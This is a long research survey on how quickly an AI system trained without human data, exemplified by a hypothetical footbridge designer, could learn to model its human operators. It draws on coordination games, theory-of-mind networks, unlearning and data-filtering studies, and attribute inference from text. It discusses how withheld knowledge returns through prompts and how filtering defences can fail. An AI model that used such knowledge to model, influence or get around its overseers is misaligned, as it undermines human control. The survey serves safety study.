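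A thousand teams would supply 50 million tokens in 19 days. At that rate, they would supply the 655 million tokens used by Jiang and colleagues' baseline in a little over eight months, and the 55% of that total needed by the pre-trained model in about four and a half months. If the whole saving applied, a model with the head start would reach the same level of prediction nearly four months sooner. The teams would supply 1 billion tokens in just over a year, and in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* the head start had disappeared by that point.

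Pooling the logs therefore matters far more than giving the system a head start. Pooling increases the supply of text by a factor of 1,000, while the largest saving in these studies is a factor of about 2.4. Jiang and colleagues obtained that saving on web text by carrying over only some of the layers from the synthetic phase. Documents could matter as much as pooling. A firm that let the developer train the system on 5,000 reports of 10,000 words each would supply about 65 million tokens at once.

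For a single team without such an archive, in-context learning looks faster. The transformer that read Wikipedia with fixed weights became much better at predicting it while reading about as much text as one team would write in 100 days. The comparison is rough because the transformer's developers had trained it specifically to learn from long inputs.

### What the loss leaves out

All these totals concern how well a network predicts text, which differs from how much it understands. After 50 million tokens, the models in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* picked the grammatical sentence from a pair about 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On 22 tests of knowledge, common sense and reasoning, they scored about 0.03, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 1 billion tokens, they scored about 77% on grammar and 0.11 on the other tests. A system that had learned this little from its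 operators' messages would probably understand few of them.

A lower loss doesn't guarantee better results on such tests either. Veitsman and colleagues found that none of their synthetic phases reliably improved scores on a wide range of language tests, while an extra phase of English Wikipedia raised the average by a little over one percentage point. Lee and colleagues found gains on some reasoning tests. For example, their model solved 37.9% of a set of school mathematics problems within 32 attempts, up from 36.6%. None of these tests measures whether a model can predict what a particular person will decide.

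The system could also learn something useful about its operators without learning English. It might need only a few hundred verdicts to learn that one reviewer rejects designs with more than a dozen kinds of part, and a team that reviews five drafts each working day would supply about 1,300 a year. None of the four studies trains a model on verdicts, so the estimate that one team would need decades to teach the system English doesn't apply to this rule.

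The studies also involve far less synthetic training than a capable system would have had. Their models have at most 3 billion parameters, and most of the synthetic phases were very short compared with the training on text that followed. A longer phase might give a larger head start, but it might also make the system too specialised. Lee and colleagues found that as they added synthetic data, the benefit kept growing with two-state grids but peaked at an intermediate amount with ten-state grids. They eventually aim to train models entirely on generated data and then teach them language from a small, carefully chosen collection of text, which would be much closer to the case of a deployed system.

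A more direct test would train two networks on a few thousand messages and decisions from one person. One network would start from long synthetic training and the other from well-chosen random weights, and researchers would compare how well each predicted that person's next decisions. Repeating the test with messages from many people could show whether pooled logs help the networks learn about an individual or only about the language everyone shares.

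## Agents trained without human data and then paired with people

The networks in those experiments read records of what people had written or done. Since 2019, several groups have trained agents only with other programs and then had those agents play games with people.

An agent may do well with a person because its strategy works whatever the person does, or because it learns something about the person during the game and adjusts. Only in the second case has the agent formed a model of the person while in use, and its score alone isn't enough to distinguish the two cases. An agent may fail because people follow conventions that nobody could work out from the rules of the game.

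### Opponents and partners

AlphaZero can beat people at chess without knowing anything about them. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small invented games to explain why an agent that beats people may still work badly with them. In the competitive game, the agent expects its opponent to make the best reply, so it picks a move that guarantees it 3 points. The person replies badly and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the players share a payoff, and the agent picks the move that leads to 8 points if its partner also plays well. The person makes a mistake and they get 1 point, the worst possible result.

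Let u(a, b) be the agent's payoff when it chooses a and the other player chooses b. In a two-player contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, the agent can aim for

max_a min_b u(a, b),

the best payoff it can secure against the most damaging reply. Nothing the person does can push the result below this value. In a shared task, an agent trained with a copy of itself learns to aim for

max_a max_b u(a, b),

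which it gets only if the partner chooses the matching b. Success against human opponents therefore requires no model of them, and the more informative studies are those in which people and agents have to work together.

### Self-play in a shared kitchen

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Both receive the same reward. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or use whatever is in front of it. One of the five kitchen layouts is a ring, where the cooks block each other unless they go round in the same direction.

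Two types of agent were trained only with other agents, one through self-play and the other in a small population. A third type was trained with a program that imitated human players. Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people, each of whom played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agents trained with the imitation program scored significantly higher than the self-play agents (p = 0.01) and the population agents (p < 0.01). They did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best of the others in the remaining two.

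The agents trained without human data had picked up rigid habits. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot, and stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the bottom one. In the ring, the agents usually expected traffic to go one way, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. *NestRL* (2026) reports that agents trained together with fixed partners still do much worse with unfamiliar ones.

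People learned the agents' habits during the game and kept out of their way. The agents changed how people behaved without predicting what they would do. An operator who finds that a system always returns the same kind of design might likewise stop asking for anything else.

Very little human data was enough to improve results. For each kitchen, the imitation program learned from about eight games between people, or roughly half an hour of play at 300 steps a minute, the speed of a later version of the game. Carroll and colleagues had made the program's task easier by choosing which features of the kitchen it would learn from. Still, a deployed system whose weights changed in use could collect a similar amount of data on its first day.

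### Artificial partners with human weaknesses

The result might suggest that agents need human data to work with people. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, found that varied artificial partners could do the job instead. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play. Because each starts from different random weights, they can settle on different habits. Keep three snapshots of each agent: untrained, half-trained and fully trained.
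2. Freeze these 96 partners and train a new agent to score as highly as possible with all of them.

The new agent has to cope with its partners' habits because it can't rely on them to adapt to it. Strouse and colleagues tested it with 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. Teams with this agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with any other agent, including one trained with an imitation of human play (p < 0.001 for each comparison). People also preferred it as a partner, though their preference for it over the agent trained on human data was only just significant (p = 0.047).

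Including weaker snapshots among the training partners mattered most. Paired with a program that imitated human players, the agent delivered 10.6 soups a game, while a version trained only with expert partners delivered 4.7. With an untrained partner, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. Training with clumsy partners also prepared the agent for clumsy people, who moved much less in the study than expert agents do. The version trained only with experts had no experience of a partner who stands still.

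Human data did have a small influence, because Strouse and colleagues used the program that imitated people to compare six population sizes. A choice among six options conveys fewer than three bits of information.

The study doesn't show whether the agent learned about individual players. The agent has a memory, so it could have. But it also used the two pots in a kitchen almost equally, as people do, and that habit suits any partner. The scores are totals for each game, so they don't show whether the agent got better at working with a person during a game.

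Varying the kitchen also helps. Carroll and colleagues had suggested training a single agent on many kitchens, and Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) did so in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Their agent played only with copies of itself, but its kitchens came from a generator that can produce about 10^17 layouts. Because every game had a new layout, a strict habit such as "always use the top pot" was useless.

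Eighty people played with the agents, 40 in each of two kitchens that the new agent had not encountered in training. The new agent scored significantly higher than an agent trained in those kitchens by Fictitious Co-Play (p < 0.001). It scored lower than an agent trained there by the best existing method, another form of self-play, but people rated the new agent the most adaptable and least frustrating of all.

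The ratings are weaker evidence of adaptation than they seem. Jha and colleagues found that the agent collided with people less often than any other agent did, and they suspect it had learned a general rule of getting out of the way. Such a rule would make the agent seem considerate to everyone, even if it didn't adapt to anyone in particular. The agent failed to learn the game without a memory, but this doesn't show that it used its memory to keep track of its partner.

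### An estimate of the partner's skill

The clearest evidence that an agent can learn about a person during play comes from a successor to that study. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the kitchens and the partners in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They also trained their agent to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later, which rewards it for anticipating its partner's next move.

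Zhang and colleagues had 73 people play one game of 200 steps with each of six types of agent. Their agent achieved the highest scores, and people rated it the most adaptable. They then examined its running state, the internal values that it updates as it plays, with three results:

- The agent predicted people's movements better than chance, although it had trained only with programs.
- With artificial partners, a simple classifier could read from the running state whether the partner was an untrained, half-trained or fully trained snapshot. The classifier became more accurate as the game went on. It found no such information in an agent trained by Jha and colleagues' method.
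- When they applied the same classifier to games with people, the players it labelled as fully trained reported the most experience with Overcooked, on average.

The agent therefore formed a crude estimate of its human partner's skill within a single game, without any change to its weights. Under the broad definition used for deployed systems, this estimate is a human model of a particular person.

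Zhang and colleagues also found that the agent acted on such estimates, though they analysed this only with artificial partners. In one situation, two pots are partly full and the agent holds an onion. If its partner is skilled, the agent drops the onion in the nearest pot and leaves the partner to finish filling it. If its partner is weak, the agent walks to the other pot, which needs only one more onion, so that at least one soup gets started.

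The findings with people are modest. The estimate of skill only loosely matched people's own reports. Beating chance at predicting movement may also be easy, because people often stand still and an agent could do well by usually predicting that they will. Zhang and colleagues say the running state captures broad skill rather than what a partner intends to do next.

Other recent studies gave agents longer with each person. In *CooT* (2025), 36 people each played eight rounds in a row with the same agent before moving to another. One agent was a transformer that uses its earlier rounds with a partner as input, and half the participants chose it as their favourite. Many said it got better over time, though by the eighth round they had also had practice. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) describes an agent that infers which strategy its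 partner is following. In a study with 119 people, it scored significantly higher than two other agents, one of them trained as a single best response to a population of partners.

These two studies tested whether agents adapt, not how training without human data affects them, so they mainly suggest that an agent can adjust to someone within a few minutes of play. A clearer test would secretly replace the person halfway through a game. An agent that had adjusted to the first person would do worse until it adjusted to the second, while one that used the same strategy with everyone would be unaffected on average. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) made such a swap with artificial partners.

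### Conventions that self-play does not find

In Overcooked, a new player can see most of what matters. The rules show that soup earns points, and there are only two directions in which to go round a ring-shaped kitchen. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) found that even agents trained by plain self-play had learned the convention that best matched people's behaviour in half of the situations where conventions differed. The board game Diplomacy leaves far more room for different conventions.

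In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Each turn, everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. A player often has more than 10^20 legal combinations of orders to choose from. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) notes that the game is designed so that no player can win without help from others. In the "no-press" version, players can't exchange messages, so they have to use their moves to show whom they will support.

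In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA for this game without human data. One of its networks proposes promising orders for every player, and another estimates how good the resulting positions are. At each turn, DORA looks for an approximate equilibrium among the proposals, where no player would gain much by changing strategy alone. Training then moves both networks towards the result.

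DORA reached a superhuman level in a two-player version of the game, France against Austria. The guarantee for two-player contests explains how it could do so without modelling anyone. In the full game, Bakhtin and colleagues found that one agent based on human games did extremely badly among six copies of DORA, and that one DORA underperformed among six agents based on human games.

Six copies of DORA beat the outsider by a wide margin, so DORA wasn't simply a weak player. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that the game probably has several stable ways to play, and that self-play settled on one that doesn't fit human habits. Further self-play wouldn't necessarily fix this, however long it ran, because each copy of DORA already expects what the others do.

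DORA's opponents in these games were programs that had learned to imitate human play from large archives. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) reports that one of them, DipNet, learned from more than 150,000 human games. The result is therefore good evidence about human conventions but only indirect evidence about how DORA would do with people, who might have adjusted to it as people did in Overcooked.

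The result also doesn't show that the conventions are hard to learn in use. DORA predicts the other players' orders with its own network, and its method doesn't update that network during a game. An agent that learned from its opponents' orders might have noticed within a few turns that they didn't play as it expected. Researchers chose to address the problem with human data. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a method that searches for strong moves but penalises departures from human-like play. The method predicted people's moves at least as well as pure imitation did, and played much better.

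People's preferences create a similar difficulty. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a version of Overcooked in which tomato soup takes many extra moves. Agents trained by self-play therefore make only onion soup. A Fictitious Co-Play agent trains with partners of many skill levels, but they all make onion soup. When a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the agent spoils it.

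### Training a network to read strangers

Some networks learn about others quickly because they are trained on one unfamiliar agent after another. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes an early example called ToMnet. Psychologists use "theory of mind" for the ability to represent what others want, believe and intend. ToMnet observes an artificial agent moving around a small grid in several past episodes, then predicts what the agent will do in a new one, without playing itself.

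One part of ToMnet turns an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers that describes the agent's character. A second part summarises what the agent has done in the current episode, and a third combines the two to predict the agent's behaviour. As ToMnet trains on thousands of agents, its weights come to hold what the agents have in common, which Rabinowitz and colleagues call a general theory of mind. The list of numbers for one agent is ToMnet's agent-specific theory of mind, which it forms in use without changing its weights.

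The simplest ToMnet experiment shows how training determines the speed of this learning. Each agent chose randomly among five actions, with its own fixed probabilities. In some populations almost every agent favoured one action, while in others most agents varied their actions. ToMnet trained on 1,000 agents from one population and saw at most ten past actions from each.

For such agents, Bayes's rule gives the best possible prediction. If an agent has chosen an action n times in N observations, the probability that it will choose it next is

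(n + α) / (N + 5α),

where α is close to zero for a population of consistent agents and larger for a population of variable ones. With the smallest and largest values that Rabinowitz and colleagues mention, the formula gives these probabilities that an agent will move left:

| Population | No observations | One move, to the left | Five moves, all to the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent agents (α = 0.01) | 20% | 96% | 99% |
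| Variable agents (α = 3) | 20% | 25% | 40% |

ToMnet's predictions came close to these ideal values. A network trained on consistent agents can therefore learn nearly everything about a new one from a single action.

The network's predictions can be badly wrong when a new agent comes from a different population than the one it trained on. After a variable agent moves left once, a network trained on consistent agents gives a 96% probability that it will move left again, when the correct figure is 25%. Similarly, if the footbridge system had trained with perfectly consistent programs, it might predict after one rejection that a reviewer will never accept designs with thirteen kinds of part, though a real reviewer may just have been in a hurry. Training ToMnet on a mixture of populations largely removed this problem, because the network learned to infer which population an agent came from as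 well as what that agent preferred.

In further experiments, ToMnet inferred the goals of agents that planned their routes. It also learned that agents with a limited view can hold false beliefs. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested this with a version of psychology's false-belief experiment, and ToMnet passed after training only on artificial agents. A model can therefore learn without human data that others can be mistaken, at least in a world this small. But ToMnet had access to the whole grid and every move, and the researchers tested its predictions only on the kinds of agents it had trained on, not on people.

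A system might also adapt to people by being generally good at exploring unfamiliar situations. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which was trained by reinforcement learning on a huge range of generated tasks in a simulated world. The researchers gave the agent and a group of human players 30 new tasks, with several attempts at each. The agent improved with practice on more than 80% of the tasks, and on most of them at least as steeply as the people did. The study tested whether the agent could discover the rules of a new world and did not test whether it could learn about people. However, an agent like this could learn how a reviewer reacts in the same way.

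*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) combines learning about another player with planning. Its agents play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a sequence model on 200,000 matches of 100 rounds between simple players with random strategies.
2. In a new match, give the model the record so far. For each possible move, use the model to simulate the next 15 rounds, including the other player's replies.
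3. Choose moves that lead to higher simulated scores more often.
4. Collect new matches played in this way, add them to the training data and repeat.

The model uses the record of the match as evidence about the other player, so the replies it simulates can change during the match while its weights stay the same. This goes further than ToMnet because the model has to predict how the other player will respond to the agent's own choices, which a system would need to do to influence an operator deliberately. However, the players were all artificial, and each had only two possible moves.

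### From kitchens to operators

In Overcooked, a partner is unusually easy to understand. The agent and the person have the same six actions, can see each other throughout, and want the same soups. The agent learns how much each soup is worth from the reward during training. Strouse and colleagues point out that their method needs a known, fixed reward and doesn't produce agents that can infer human preferences in general. The footbridge system's operators, by contrast, do a different job from the system, and most of their reasons never appear in its input.

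Evidence also arrives much faster in a game. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a person makes up to 200 visible moves in one game. At five drafts a working day, the footbridge team would take eight weeks to give 200 verdicts, and many of those would reflect the bridge's faults rather than the reviewer's habits. A bridge designer might therefore need months to form an estimate that an agent can form within one game of Overcooked, unless the operators also wrote comments.

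Other differences suggest that the games understate what a capable system could learn. The Overcooked agents are small networks, and the ones Jha and colleagues trained lose their memory after every game. The Overcooked agents also gain little from knowing a partner well, because games are short and a good general strategy already earns a high score. Richens and colleagues' theorem links detailed knowledge of an environment to competence at goals that take many steps, and a year of design reviews would provide such goals.

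Artificial agents vary in skill, consistency and speed, as people do, so a system can practise estimating these traits without human data. With that practice, the footbridge system could probably learn that one reviewer is more careful than another. The Diplomacy result suggests that such practice is not enough for learning human conventions, because a system can master the rules of a task and still expect the wrong conventions. The footbridge system would have to learn from dealing with people what a reviewer means by "provisional" and which omissions count as dishonest.

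A system's training environment seems to determine how soon it starts to learn about whoever it works with. Garrabrant's concern about knowledge of agents in general applies to all the cooperative agents here, since they always trained with another player. Yet Zhang and colleagues could read a partner's skill from an agent that had met many kinds of partner and had practised predicting what would happen next, but not from one that had met only copies of itself. An AI footbridge designer trained on theorems and simulated structures would be even less prepared, and would first have to discover that the verdicts came from an agent.

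## Knowledge withheld from training and supplied in the prompt

Some developers of language models already leave some subjects out of training, usually because the knowledge could help someone make a weapon. They face a smaller version of the question about STEM AI, since a model that never learned a subject may still come across it in use. Researchers have studied this by keeping a subject out of a model's training and then putting it in the prompt, the text the model receives with a request. The model's weights stay fixed, so whatever it gains comes from in-context learning.

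### Why a removed subject can return

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, set out the general argument. They were writing about unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model. The best result unlearning can achieve is a model that behaves as if it had never trained on the material. Shumailov and colleagues argue that even this model can act as if it had the knowledge once someone explains the subject in the prompt. If M is the original model, M' the model after removal, x a question about the removed subject and c the explanation, their claim is that

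M(x) ≈ M'(c + x).

They call this return "ununlearning", and apply the term to knowledge that a model never had as well as to knowledge it has lost.

The paper's example uses six basic features: ears, eyes, a tail, being big, being striped and galloping. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. A developer who doesn't want the model to reason about tigers can delete the concept of a tiger, but has to keep "big" and "striped" because the model needs them to understand zebras. One sentence in the prompt, describing a tiger as a big, striped cat, then restores the deleted concept. Deleting "big" and "striped" as well would make this harder, but the model would also lose the concept of a zebra.

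Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. They ran no experiment, and their argument holds only if someone can rebuild the missing concept from parts the model still has.

### A filtered model that could still read

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested a case of this kind. They wanted language models that knew little about the biology relevant to biological weapons, and measured this with questions on a harmless stand-in for the dangerous knowledge. They filtered the training data as follows:

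1. A language model extracted key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject.
2. A program searched every training document for these terms. More than 90% of the documents contained too few of them to need any further check.
3. In the stricter version, the researchers discarded all the rest, which came to about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase. In the milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the final phase and kept the harmless ones, so that the filter removed only about 5% there.

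They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used in training.

The original multiple-choice questions could overstate what a model knew, since a program that always picked the longest of four answers would score 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a second test in which the model judged each answer separately. On that test, the filtered models did about as well as chance. Their general abilities showed no noticeable decline.

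The filtered models also resisted retraining on the missing subject, through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant text. At the rate assumed earlier for the footbridge team, one team would need more than 300 years to write that much, and 1,000 teams would need about four months. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) made relearning even slower. While training a model on filtered text, they regularly adjusted its weights to make it worse at predicting medical text. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

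Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions with the help of a language model, each based on the abstract of a scientific paper, and asked them with and without the abstract. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well when given the abstract. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of safety research, notes the same weakness, warning that a model trained without a capability may still acquire it through online search. No filtering study from 2026 appears to have repeated the test with the passage in the prompt.

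The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so a good score shows that a model can find an answer in a passage, which is much less than having the expertise. O'Brien and colleagues add that someone who can look up such a passage for the model could also read it without the model's help. That is some reassurance about what a user might learn, but the concern with the footbridge system is what the system learns, and an engineer who mentions a colleague's habits in a request gives it information it lacked.

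One defence, Circuit-Breaking, did reduce the models' use of such passages. It trains a network to disrupt its own processing of examples from a chosen subject. It did not withstand every attack that O'Brien and colleagues tried. It would also suit a STEM AI badly, because developers would have to train the system on examples of information about people, which human-free training is supposed to exclude.

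O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but less well for general tendencies such as rudeness. Much of what a language model knows about people is spread across many documents, because almost anything a person writes reveals something about how people think. A filter strict enough to remove it would leave hardly any text, so developers have a reason to start from generated data instead.

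### A model from 1930 tries to program

Filtering experiments withhold only a narrow subject. Language models trained only on old text lack much more, including every later event, invention and word. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained the best-known of these models, talkie, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, drawn from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions (*Introducing talkie*). It has 13 billion parameters, and *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes it as one of the largest of its kind.

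Levine and colleagues asked whether models like this could learn to program from examples. They gave pairs of models a standard test of short problems in Python, a modern programming language. Both models in each pair had the same architecture, but one had trained on the old text and the other on modern web pages, which include computer code. The prompt contained a few randomly chosen Python programs as examples, and a problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts was correct.

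The models trained on old text did far worse than those trained on the web, though they improved slowly with size. All their correct answers were either one-line programs or small changes to an example in the prompt. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the function that decodes it. It copied the encoding function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. It could have learned that idea from the old text, but the notation came from the prompt.

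A few examples therefore didn't come close to replacing training on code. This suggests that the footbridge system would learn much less about people from a handful of operators' comments than a language model learns in training. But the test provides little evidence about how much a model could learn from a long prompt. With a programming manual and several thousand worked examples, the model might have programmed much better.

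Some of the knowledge meant to be withheld also got into the training data. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations, probably because the filter missed modern introductions, footnotes or misdated documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a similar surprise, in which researchers could get basic French from an early language model whose training data seemed to contain none. It adds that unwanted material often appears in otherwise harmless documents. When a model seems to learn something from a prompt, the prompt may only have brought out what the model had already learned from such material in training.

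Talkie picked up more modern influence when Levine and colleagues trained it to hold a conversation. They built the first exercises from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used a present-day language model to grade the answers. After this grading, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters tended to answer in lists, like a modern web article. The feedback had changed the model's weights, moving its answers toward the style the grading model scored highly.

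Even so, talkie's training on older text helps it predict text about the world after 1930. According to *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), talkie's loss is about 1.1 bits per byte on text from before its cutoff and 1.6 on later text. Llama 3.1 shows almost the same proportional rise on text from after its own cutoff in 2023. On text about a decade it was not trained on, talkie can start at roughly the loss that Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich's transformer, trained on generated data, reached only after a million bytes of Wikipedia, though the comparison is rough because the passages differ.

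### Kalamang from one book

In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested whether a language model could translate Kalamang, a Papuan language it had not been trained on. *Cartridges* (2025) says that Kalamang has virtually no presence on the web, and that the test gives the model a grammar book, a word list and 375 pairs of Kalamang and English sentences.

The usual score, chrF, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short strings of characters a translation shares with a correct one. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tanzer and colleagues reached 45.8 translating English into Kalamang, and that a linguist scored 57.0 on the same task. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could fit the whole book in its prompt, later scored 59.1.

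The model's lead over the linguist may not mean much. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) point out that the test sets had only 50 short, easy sentences each, and that the linguist may have learned from the test sentences during the test. They combined the two sets and used a stricter version of the score that accounts for word order. They divided the book into its example translations and its explanations of grammar, and gave a smaller Gemini model one part or the other. For comparison, they updated the weights of NLLB, a dedicated translation model, on the book's example sentences.

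| Model and material | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini with no material | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Gemini with the explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Gemini with the example translations only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Gemini with the whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| NLLB, with weights updated on the example sentences | 34.2 | 28.6 |

With the book in its prompt, Gemini did as well as a model trained on Kalamang, or better. But that model was trained on only the book's 1,200 or so sentences, and the full collection of translated Kalamang sentences has only about 3,300. Nepali, which has plenty of text, is a more demanding comparison. Gemini scored 65.2 from Nepali into English with no help, while its best score from Kalamang, with additional sentences and the word list, was 46.6. Scores for different languages aren't strictly comparable, but the large gap suggests that the book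 replaced only part of what ordinary training provides.

Nearly all the benefit came from the examples, which make up less than a fifth of the book. Aycock and colleagues found that the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt predicted the score, and that the book's explanations added nothing significant to this. If the same holds for facts about people, a system might learn more from a record of what a reviewer accepted and rejected than from a page describing the reviewer's principles.

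Using such material is partly a skill that models can practise. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to translate 11 languages other than Kalamang. Each prompt included dictionary entries, example sentences and, for most languages, passages of grammar, and the model was rewarded for translating well. Training raised its chrF score for translating English into Kalamang from 25.6 to 34.6 when the prompt included such material, but only from 14.7 to 16.9 when it did not, so the model had mainly learned to use what it was given. It scored 51.6 when translating into German from varieties of Romansh that it had trained on.

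One Kalamang sentence means "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold." The model translated it as "Rustam sees and hears the sound" without the material in its prompt, and as "Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold" with it. The model wrote plausible English both times, but it needed the material to come close to the original meaning.

The developer of the footbridge system would have good reason to train the same skill, since the system must follow a new specification for every job. A system that has learned to study specifications closely might study the rest of its input just as closely, including the order of the operators' corrections.

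### What these models already had

The models in all these experiments could already read and had most of the concepts they needed. Someone who learns from the grammar book that "sor" is the Kalamang word for fish doesn't have to learn what a fish is, or that a dog might eat one. The filtered models had the concept of a virus, and talkie had the concept of shifting a letter along the alphabet. In the terms of Shumailov and colleagues, these models lacked the tiger but still had the stripes. A system trained without human data, like the networks trained only on generated sequences, would also lack much of this underlying knowledge.

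An invented calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose a system has 1,000 concepts, and a new concept is a combination of three of them. There are about 166 million such combinations, so picking out the right one takes about 27 bits. Now suppose the system lacks those three concepts too, and has to build each of them from three simpler ones, again out of 1,000. It needs four definitions, or about 109 bits. If d layers of concepts are missing beneath the new one, the number of definitions is

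(3^(d+1) − 1)/2.

With five missing layers, the system needs 364 definitions and about 9,900 bits. Concepts often share parts, which would lower the total, and real concepts rarely follow such a regular pattern. Even so, a result for one missing layer can't replace a result for six.

Operators would also be unlikely to supply the lower layers. A scientific abstract can fill a gap in a filtered model because scientists write abstracts for readers who already know everything else. Engineers write for such readers too. An engineer who tells the footbridge system that the client has been nervous since the flood assumes that the reader knows what a client is, what a flood does to a town and why a flood would make a client nervous. Talkie could follow most of this. The footbridge system would first have to learn to read the messages, then work all of this out from many of them, none of which explains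 it.

Some facts about people need no such background, because the system can express them in concepts it already has. Examples are a pedestrian's weight and how many kinds of part a reviewer will accept. The footbridge system could learn a fact like this from a single line of input, much as the filtered models could use an abstract in their prompt. A belief or a motive is much harder to convey to a system that has only dealt with theorems.

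The number of missing layers also depends on what the developers use in place of human data. Rabinowitz and colleagues' ToMnet learned from artificial agents alone that others can be mistaken. A system with that background would already have most of what it needs to understand that a reviewer believes something false about a bridge, and its operators would only need to tell it about the reviewer and the bridge. A system trained on theorems instead would lack more of that structure.

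Researchers could measure the effect of missing layers directly by generating a world in which they control how concepts build on one another. They could train one model without the top layer, another without the top two, and so on, then count how much text each one needs in its prompt to catch up. The models trained on old text offer a cruder version of this test, because their cutoffs range from 1875 to 1930. At present they also differ in size and data quality, so a fair comparison would need new models that differ only in cutoff date.

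## What requests, feedback and tasks reveal about people

The footbridge system can learn about its operators only from what reaches it through its deployment channels. Much of the evidence about what those channels contain comes from chatbots, whose successes depend partly on what they learned from human text.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about always getting stuck at a junction, waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, concluded that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre. The comment doesn't name a city, so only a reader who knew how people drive in Melbourne could infer this from it.

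If a model trained on human text can infer a fact (A) from an input (X), then X and general human knowledge (K) together determine A, or at least make it very likely. The model's success shows that X gives a lot of information about A to a reader who already has K, which means I(A; X | K) is large. A system trained without human data has X but not K, and the information X alone gives about A, I(A; X), could be zero.

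The footbridge system might gain general knowledge of people from its other inputs, but a chatbot's success doesn't show whether it would, or how long that would take.

A model can also guess correctly from general knowledge alone. If it assumes that the user of an engineering tool is an adult, it will nearly always be right without reading the input. Its accuracy is therefore informative only when compared with that of a guess that ignores the input.

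### What ordinary writing gives away

Staab and colleagues tested nine language models on 520 public Reddit profiles with an average of 11 comments each. The researchers first read the profiles and recorded what they could infer about eight attributes, including age, sex, location and income. GPT-4 then read the comments without seeing which forums they came from. Its first guess matched the researchers' answer 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 62.5% for income to about 98% for sex.

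Staab and colleagues took the comments from forums where people were likely to mention personal details. They scored only the 1,066 labels they were reasonably sure of, which is about two per profile out of a possible eight. The test therefore shows that GPT-4 could infer most of what a careful human reader could, not that 11 comments reveal 85% of a person's attributes.

Accuracy also depended on the model. Given the same comments, the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 got 51% of the labels right, and the 70-billion-parameter version got 66%. This supports Christiano's worry that a more capable successor could find more in old records. However, larger language models also tend to contain more information about people, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better reasoning from that of better general knowledge.

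Conversations with chatbots can reveal more about people than forum posts do. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a language model inferred an average of nine attributes from each of 240 synthetic conversations, or 43% of those on the researchers' list. Its first guess was correct 76.5% of the time. Mental health is a subject that invites personal disclosure, and the synthetic conversations revealed some attributes significantly more often than a comparison set did, and others less often. According to the research summarised in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), conversations can also reveal personality traits, and a system can infer more about a person over repeated use.

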